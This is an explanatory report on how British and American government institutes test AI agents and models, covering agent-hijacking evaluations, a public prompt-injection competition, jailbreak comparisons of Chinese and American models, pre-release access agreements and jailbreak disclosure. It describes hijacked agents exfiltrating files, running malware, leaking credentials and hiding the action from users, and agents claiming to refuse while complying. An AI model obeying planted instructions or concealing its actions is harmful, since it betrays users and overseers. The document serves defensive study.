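A refusal counted as a pass when the user wanted something harmful and as a failure when the request was harmless, so an agent that refused everything couldn't get a perfect safety score. But on the tasks with a hidden danger, an agent could also fail because it couldn't use its tools, so a low score might reflect a lack of skill rather than carelessness. Seah and colleagues partly addressed this by also recording whether each agent wrote clearly, invented information or contradicted itself, for instance by claiming to refuse a task while carrying it out.

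Even with a measure as simple as a pass rate, two institutes could publish different safety scores from the same transcripts if they count inconclusive results differently. Suppose an agent passes 70 tasks and fails 20, while technical faults make the other 10 impossible to judge. The exercise's formula divides the passes by all 100 tasks, which gives 70 per cent. Leaving out the 10 unclear cases would give 78 per cent.

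Two other models judged the agents' work, and people then checked it. The developer of one judge claimed support only for English, so the exercise could test how well an automated judge works in other languages. The organisers measured how often each judge's verdict differed from the human one. However, the human markers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them and made the judges look more accurate than they were. Having at least some people mark without seeing those verdicts would be a better check.

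Drawing on lessons from the Network's previous exercise, the organisers used two judges instead of one, collected more detailed human comments and translated the judges' instructions as well as the tasks. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because programmers in different countries translate different parts of their code. The institutes followed local practice where they could, which made each test more realistic but meant that the agents didn't face exactly the same test in every language.

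According to AISI, the Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance. Its members have also begun to discuss how much to publish. Canada's institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreak details. Another country could then repeat the method, but could repeat the exact test only if the institutes shared the withheld material privately.

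## The US centre's published tests of agents and of Chinese models

CAISI names the models in many of its published results, unlike the Network in its fraud tests. Its tests of agents began with agent hijacking, and vulnerability to hijacking became one of its main criticisms of Chinese models.

A stranger might try to hijack the bookshop's agent by e-mailing the shop an instruction to order 200 copies of a cookbook. The owner has only asked the agent to list the day's urgent e-mails, but the agent may follow the stranger's instruction and buy the books.

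CAISI considers this a new form of an old computer security problem, which arises when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. An agent usually receives the owner's request and the stranger's e-mail in the same input.

### The evaluation of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* first appeared in January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The centre's staff tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. Anthropic has since released several newer generations, so the success rates are out of date, but the lessons about testing still apply.

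The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious goals for the attacker, such as running an untrusted program on the user's computer or sending all the user's files to a stranger. They often got the agent to do these things too.

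The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured the success rate on another, so the increase wasn't just a result of fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

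A tester who had used only the existing attacks would therefore have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that improvement was a poor guide to how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

CAISI also warned against relying on average success rates. The average across five attack tasks was 57 per cent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A hypothetical attack that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and costs the victim $50,000 each time it does would cause an average of $5,000 of damage per attempt, compared with $90 for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and costs $100.

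### What repeated attempts add

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. CAISI tested the effect of repetition by trying each attack on the five tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

This increase is large but much smaller than the formula predicts. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, all 25 would fail in fewer than one in a billion cases. In CAISI's test, all 25 failed in about a fifth of cases.

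The likely reason is that an attack works well in some situations and hardly ever in others. If it never works in 20 per cent of situations and has a 71 per cent chance per attempt in the rest, a single attempt succeeds 57 per cent of the time on average and 25 attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, which matches CAISI's results. Other splits would also fit, but they all need a sizeable group of situations in which repeating the attack barely helps.

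The same problem affects the 1 per cent example. If one bookshop in 100 has an agent that always obeys the planted instruction and the other 99 have agents that never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who sends 100 e-mails to one randomly chosen shop has a 1 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who sends one e-mail to each shop will hijack one agent. The expected number of victims across many targets is the number of targets times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent.

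The attempts also stop being independent when either side learns from them. An attacker who improves the e-mail after each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose address the shop blocks after the third e-mail will do worse.

### A public competition to hijack agents

The January 2025 tests relied on a small group of government red-teamers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger effort, a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. AISI and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded.

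The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attacker controlled one piece of material the agent read, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most scenarios, the attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

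At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because the secrecy rule also required them to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it well enough in about half of those.

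A success rate of 0.5 per cent would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in about 139 independent attempts, but the attempts were clearly not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scored scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but Opus 4.5 was probably much easier to hijack in some scenarios than in others.

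A model's ability made little difference to how often attacks succeeded, as AISI had also found. The correlation between attack success and GPQA scores was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The company that made the model seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi.

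After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

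This pattern is bad for users of weaker models, because an attacker can develop an attack on a strong model and then use it against weaker ones. It also suggests that a tester with little time should start with attacks that have worked on the best-defended models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single step, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would normally know less. But the rates are averages that include many failures by less skilled participants, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The later tests showed that someone who already has a good attack could do much better than the average. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode off. Kimi K2, the one model tested both ways, was somewhat more resistant with it on (30 per cent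 of the collected attacks worked, against 35 per cent with it off).

Staff of CAISI and AISI co-wrote the paper, but so did staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all had models in the ranking. This is less of a problem because participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't choose to go easy on one company.

CAISI received the full data from the competition and plans to use it to improve its own security tests. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that fixed sets of attacks can't keep up with attackers who continually adapt, and that competitions partly solve this. Gray Swan has since repeated the event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

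### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests.

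Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

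A ratio such as "12 times" can describe a difference between 1 and 12 per cent or between 8 and 96 per cent. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates for one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to send out a security code. Agents on DeepSeek's R1 tried to do so in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models. A business could hardly use an agent that did this so often without adding its own protections.

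CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Ticong, V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent.

### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's later reports contain less about security than its first. The table covers five assessments from September 2025 to July 2026, the last done jointly with AISI.

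| Published | Chinese model | Main American comparisons | Hijacking and jailbreak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Much weaker than the American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | None reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview (capability only) | Mixed |
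| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | No separate tests reported, but safeguards didn't stop cyberattack tasks |

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though less capable than the best American ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the model scored 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 49.5 per cent for the open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI found it heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

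CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than scores a company selects itself. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test to check that it was running the model correctly. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven sets of tests.

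Z.ai, another Beijing company, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains its most detailed security results since the DeepSeek report. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the best for each model and type of task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks on each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models had nine months earlier, though CAISI had changed its hijacking tests in the meantime.

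GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when working as an agent on 10 tasks that involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI concluded that the safeguards depend too much on whether a request sounds malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

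### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before Moonshot had published the parameters.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in writing exploits for 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, where an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In CAISI's own report earlier in July, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between such reports may mean very little.

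The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in 10 attempts. This shows that Kimi K3 can do it, but its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

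Kimi K3's step 17 is close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's April results. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so Kimi K3 is about five months behind on this measure. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that this gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but it seems to be getting shorter.

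Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released the parameters as planned, under a custom licence, so other organisations can now run the model themselves.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone. That estimate is much less certain than those for the other models.

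### Was like compared with like?

A hosted American model has filters around it, while an open-weight model that an organisation runs on its own computers has none unless the organisation adds them. A comparison between the two may therefore measure the filters as well as the models.

CAISI's capability comparisons in the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments are reasonably fair. It tested the American models with their service filters off, so that a filter couldn't lower their scores. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, though, so a model that refuses more often may still look less capable than it is.

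For its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI instead left the American models' filters on, as ordinary customers would find them, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters. It discloses this in an appendix and warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

Filters can greatly change a model's test results. Suppose two models have identical training and each answers 40 per cent of malicious requests. If one sits behind a filter that blocks 80 per cent of those answers, the user receives answers to only 8 per cent of the requests. The unfiltered model would look five times worse even though the two models are equally good at refusing.

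Filters probably don't explain the whole gap in the DeepSeek report. To reduce 94 per cent to 8 per cent, a filter would have to block more than 91 per cent of the harmful answers. The report also included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that anyone can run without a hosted service's filters. If gpt-oss was one of the four models behind the 8 per cent average, it answered at most 32 per cent of the requests, which is still far below 94 per cent. Separate figures for gpt-oss would be the fairest comparison, and CAISI should have put them in its public summary instead of an average for the American models.

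Whether the comparison is fair also depends on the question it is meant to answer. CAISI's setup suits a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model that it would run itself without extra filters, because CAISI tested the two in those forms. The results can't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, or how safe DeepSeek's own hosted service is.

For open-weight models, hijacking results are more useful than jailbreak results. A criminal can remove the model's refusals without a jailbreak, but an owner who uses an agent for legitimate work has no reason to weaken its resistance to hijacking.

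The public competition is a useful check on CAISI's contrast between American and Chinese models. The most vulnerable model in it was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model. When the researchers reused the successful attacks, 53 per cent worked on China's Qwen3 VL and 51 per cent on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Claude and GPT models did well, so CAISI was right that the DeepSeek models were weaker than the American models it compared them with. But those American models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the best defended in the competition and don't represent American models in general.

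### Security findings or trade policy?

CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the "adversary AI" label.

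Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, made this complaint most forcefully. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a "political hit piece" and protectionism presented as security research. He has an interest in the matter, since he makes models without safeguards and argues for users' freedom to run them.

Some of Hartford's criticisms are sound. He points out that a model running on a company's own computers doesn't send data to China, unlike DeepSeek's app, and that CAISI found no hidden surveillance in the models. CAISI's finding about stolen login details concerned agents that an outside attacker had hijacked in a simulation, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that DeepSeek's models steal passwords. Hartford also objects that CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias, and its test counted only Communist Party narratives, so it couldn't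 detect any other slant.

Other criticisms are weaker. Hartford says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. He also objects to CAISI's private tests. Like DualChem, they are harder for outsiders to check, but they are also harder for developers to train their models on. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a public test, and 34 points behind on CAISI's private software test. The difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek had trained on public questions, because V4 Pro was also 39 points behind on a public cyber test.

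In its later reports, CAISI said that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap for its ability, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. CAISI could have left out these favourable findings, so the reports don't look like a campaign against Chinese models.

The choice of subjects is harder to defend. CAISI's instructions single out Chinese models for published evaluations, and the centre's web page lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks. Even if each measurement is accurate, readers who see detailed reports on Chinese models' weaknesses and few on American ones may get a distorted picture. Lutnick's conclusion also goes well beyond the evidence, because tests of three models from one company can't show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous.

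Buyers still need comparisons like these. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, and few of the organisations using them could run such tests themselves. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who said the results confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were "easier to subvert". Worries about security are also holding back the adoption of agents in federal agencies, according to a CAISI statement cited by the America First Policy Institute, which campaigns for wider use of AI in government.

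The most useful report for a buyer would run the same hijacking tests on American and Chinese models, with the filters that customers normally get and with none. It would include American open-weight models and weaker American closed ones, with a separate score for each. CAISI already has most of the methods needed, including the automated search for new attacks that it used on GLM-5.2.

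## Access to unreleased models and the repair of flaws

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its open-weight models. A closed model such as GPT or Claude runs on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can test only what the developer lets them use. Government testers usually get more access than ordinary customers, and the kind of access determines which questions they can answer.

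### Grades of access

The bookshop's customers can only type questions into its website. A tester the owner trusts might also get next month's version of the assistant, a copy with the ban on spoilers removed, an unfinished filter, or the owner's notes on earlier successful attacks on the assistant. Testers of frontier models can get the same five kinds of access.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they can't find out |
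|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an attack gets through everything that protects the product on sale | What the model could do behind its refusals, and often which safeguard stopped an attack |
| Unreleased model | Dangerous abilities and flaws, while the company can still change or delay the release | How the final version behaves, if the company changes the model afterwards |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do at its best | How hard the safeguards are to break |
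| Safeguard prototypes | Weaknesses in a filter or monitor before it goes into use | Whether the finished product has other gaps |
| Internal documents | Where the weak points probably are, and which flaws the company already knows about | How long an attacker without the documents would need |

Testers learn most when they have several versions of a model with different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could then compare a jailbroken answer with the same model's answer without safeguards to measure how much of the model's ability the jailbreak had unlocked.

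Anthropic also let the testers see its classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. Such feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A combination lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who hears a click whenever a dial is right needs at most 30 tries.

Such help makes the time experts take to find a flaw harder to interpret, because outsiders would probably need longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that AISI found some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding. But somebody could still have found those flaws by luck or with leaked documents. Finding nothing is also better evidence of security when the team had deep access than when it had to guess how the safeguards worked.

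CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the two companies had also shared their training data, but neither company lists this in its own account. Without information about training, testers may find that a model misbehaves but not know why. AISI's researchers had this difficulty when they studied Claude Mythos 5's behaviour.

### The testing agreements

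Britain's institute started first. It has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). OpenAI's agreement with the institute dates from June 2024, according to Dataconomy (2024).

The American centre announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. The centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

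On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

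CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The official purpose NIST emphasised had also changed, from research into safety risks and ways to reduce them in 2024 to national security and the state of international competition in AI in 2026. NIST also wrote of "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can tell a company about a flaw, but the company decides whether to repair it.

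The British government has published the full text of one agreement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It promises AISI, which is part of DSIT, "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months and isn't legally binding. It doesn't mention unreleased models or models without safeguards, so it doesn't show which grades of access AISI gets.

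Most of the memorandum is about other matters, including a possible version of Gemini for government departments and priority access to scientific tools for British researchers. AISI therefore tests a company from which its own department hopes to get other benefits. The memorandum addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by ruling out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in future government purchasing. AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research agreement on the same day. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists joint work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects.

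Microsoft announced its agreements with both institutes on 5 May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests. Microsoft and AISI will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

The public therefore knows who signed, when, and roughly for what purpose. Neither the announcements nor the published memorandum states how long before a release the testers receive a model, whether they need the company's consent to publish, or how soon the company must respond to a serious flaw. The lead time can determine which tests are possible, since three days would be enough for automated tests but not for AISI's full expert red-teaming. CAISI has also published reports on only a small share of its evaluations,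 and outsiders can't tell what it found in the rest.

### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes, giving the most detailed public accounts of what testers do with their access. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm the work but refer readers to the companies for details, so nearly everything the public knows about the repairs comes from the companies that made them.

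CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, and learned how the system was built. After OpenAI released it in July 2025, CAISI attacked the finished product and found two new vulnerabilities. At first they seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. (CyberScoop attributes this first impression to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, which succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

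CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day but doesn't mention a retest. The speed suggests that OpenAI repaired ordinary software faults rather than the agent's susceptibility to hijacking, which no developer has found a way to eliminate. If the attack needed all its parts, removing one would have been enough to stop it. CAISI could have confirmed that by running the same attack again, but it would have needed a new search to find out whether something else could replace the missing part.

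The two flaws in this case were serious only together, so a company that assessed each reported flaw separately might have given both the lowest priority.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

AISI's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse was slower and more in-depth. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. During the tests, OpenAI switched off account bans and sometimes other protections so that AISI could examine one part of the system at a time.

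AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. OpenAI responded to some by changing its product's software, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Tests of the complete product also revealed faulty settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. Testers who had examined only the classifiers could easily have missed these faults, because a classifier can't block material that isn't sent to it.

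AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two met about once a week. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the moderation system as a whole had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI argues that this many warnings would probably have got a real attacker banned.

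This is good evidence of improvement, though OpenAI doesn't report how many hours AISI needed at the beginning and at the end. The argument about bans is weaker, because the bans were turned off during AISI's attacks. If developing a jailbreak set off 200 warnings and OpenAI closed an account after 10, an attacker would need about 20 accounts. That might stop a lone novice but probably not an organised group.

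### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also gave the testers details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses and lists of specific forbidden requests. During critical periods they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

The testers found flaws both before and after the models' release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the flaws individually. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards instead, because it thought the underlying weakness would allow similar jailbreaks even after a patch. CyberScoop took the restructuring as a measure of how severe the jailbreak was, though Anthropic did not give severity as its reason.

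Anthropic has since given the institutes its newer systems too, so they have been able to attack the rebuilt safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether they tried the old jailbreak on the new design, or what happened if they did. When it wrote its account, Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers' automated system had produced, to improve its protections.

A proper retest has two parts. If a customer tricks the bookshop's assistant into naming a murderer, the owner can block the trick and then try it again herself to see whether the repair works. To learn whether the assistant has become any harder to fool, she has to let the customer try something new. Of the work described in September 2025, only AISI's repeated rounds with OpenAI clearly included this second part. The configuration error in the GPT-5.5 test showed that even a long partnership doesn't guarantee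 a final check.

### Vulnerability disclosure

Most people who come across a flaw have no agreement with the company. Ordinary software has an established custom, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows it a limited time to repair the flaw, and may then publish it. The *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to set up a dedicated e-mail address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can act on it. The software industry also has a shared process, known as CVE, for validating flaws and ranking them by the damage they could do (techUK, 2025).

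On 2 September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far this practice can work for AI safeguards. They drew partly on AISI's experience judging one of Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions, according to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The two bodies broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report ways past a model's safeguards, with or without a reward.

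Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies advised developers to define what counts as a success, look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting the public, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They also listed questions they couldn't yet answer, several about how a jailbreak differs from a software bug.

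One of those questions was how to repair a weakness once somebody has found it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that models learn from data instead of following logic written by a programmer, so their flaws are often difficult to locate precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave a slightly different version working, but blocking too broadly will annoy customers who ask innocent questions.

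Severity is also harder to judge because it depends on where a company uses the model. A jailbreak that reveals the ending of a novel in the bookshop's assistant might do real damage in an agent that can make payments. The person who finds it may not know which products run on the model.

A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure, argued that universal jailbreaks are therefore a coordination problem rather than one company's bug. The comparison with software holds up better here, since many software products share components and can share a flaw. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, has arranged repairs among several companies at once since 1988. AI developers could use a similar arrangement, even if they can't fix a jailbreak with a simple patch.

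Publishing the details of a flaw after its repair is riskier for AI models than for ordinary software. Once customers have installed the fix for a software bug, the published details are of limited use to an attacker. But the details of a blocked jailbreak may still help someone find a variation that works, and the developer of an open-weight model can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests a compromise in which researchers may describe their work in general terms after the repair but keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

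They also describe how far practice fell short of the British advice as of August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. To report one related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher first had to be accepted into the company's reward programme, under a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Such an agreement can stop a researcher from warning governments, and may prevent them from telling a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone without such an agreement, and researchers who use it may tell other affected companies.

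Government testers get much more attention than outsiders do. Within a business day, OpenAI fixed the problem CAISI had found. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. That is one person's experience with one company, but Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, reports that even companies that listen dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines for repairs.

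Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify every affected company at the same time and later publish how long the repairs took. Both report jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from it, but so would companies that now learn of a shared flaw only after somebody has posted it online. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, which passes reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though the tool will achieve little unless companies choose to respond.

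### Does dependence soften the findings?

A critic of the voluntary agreements can argue that a tester who depends on a company's goodwill will treat it leniently. Because the agreements are non-binding, a company that disliked a report could give AISI less time with its next model, or none. AISI's staff could avoid this without falsifying anything, by leaving out a company's name, describing a finding mildly or letting the company announce it. The institutes did leave the details of the September 2025 repairs to the companies, and AISI's comparison of a 10-minute jailbreak with a 7-hour one doesn't name either system.

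AISI's 2026 posts are evidence against the objection, because they named GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 when reporting the models' unsanctioned attacks. The companies evidently didn't end AISI's access in response. Its October study tested newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI than those in the July incident, with the cyber classifiers turned off. Still, published findings can't show what AISI has left unpublished. An agreement that openly allowed AISI to publish without the company's consent, after a fixed time for repairs, would be a much better answer to the critic.

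A company that shut AISI out would also lose the government's help and the chance to repair flaws before criminals find them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all say that they need governments' knowledge of national security for this kind of testing.

Defenders of voluntary access also argue that compulsion would give testers less help. A law that makes a company hand over a model can hardly make its engineers build special test versions, meet the testers every week and volunteer their suspicions about weak points. A company that feared punishment might also have its lawyers check every document first. The September 2025 accounts support part of this argument, since both companies credit close cooperation with finding flaws that a single, shallower test might have missed.

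They don't show that compulsion would end such cooperation. Voluntary access also lets a careless company stay out. xAI joined CAISI's agreements 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. A law could require a minimum, such as a copy of every frontier model some weeks before release, and leave deeper work to voluntary agreements. The defenders' reply would count against such a law only if companies then withdrew their extra help. The European Union may provide the first evidence of whether they would, because it has given its AI Office power to demand access.

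## How Washington uses the results, and who controls the tester

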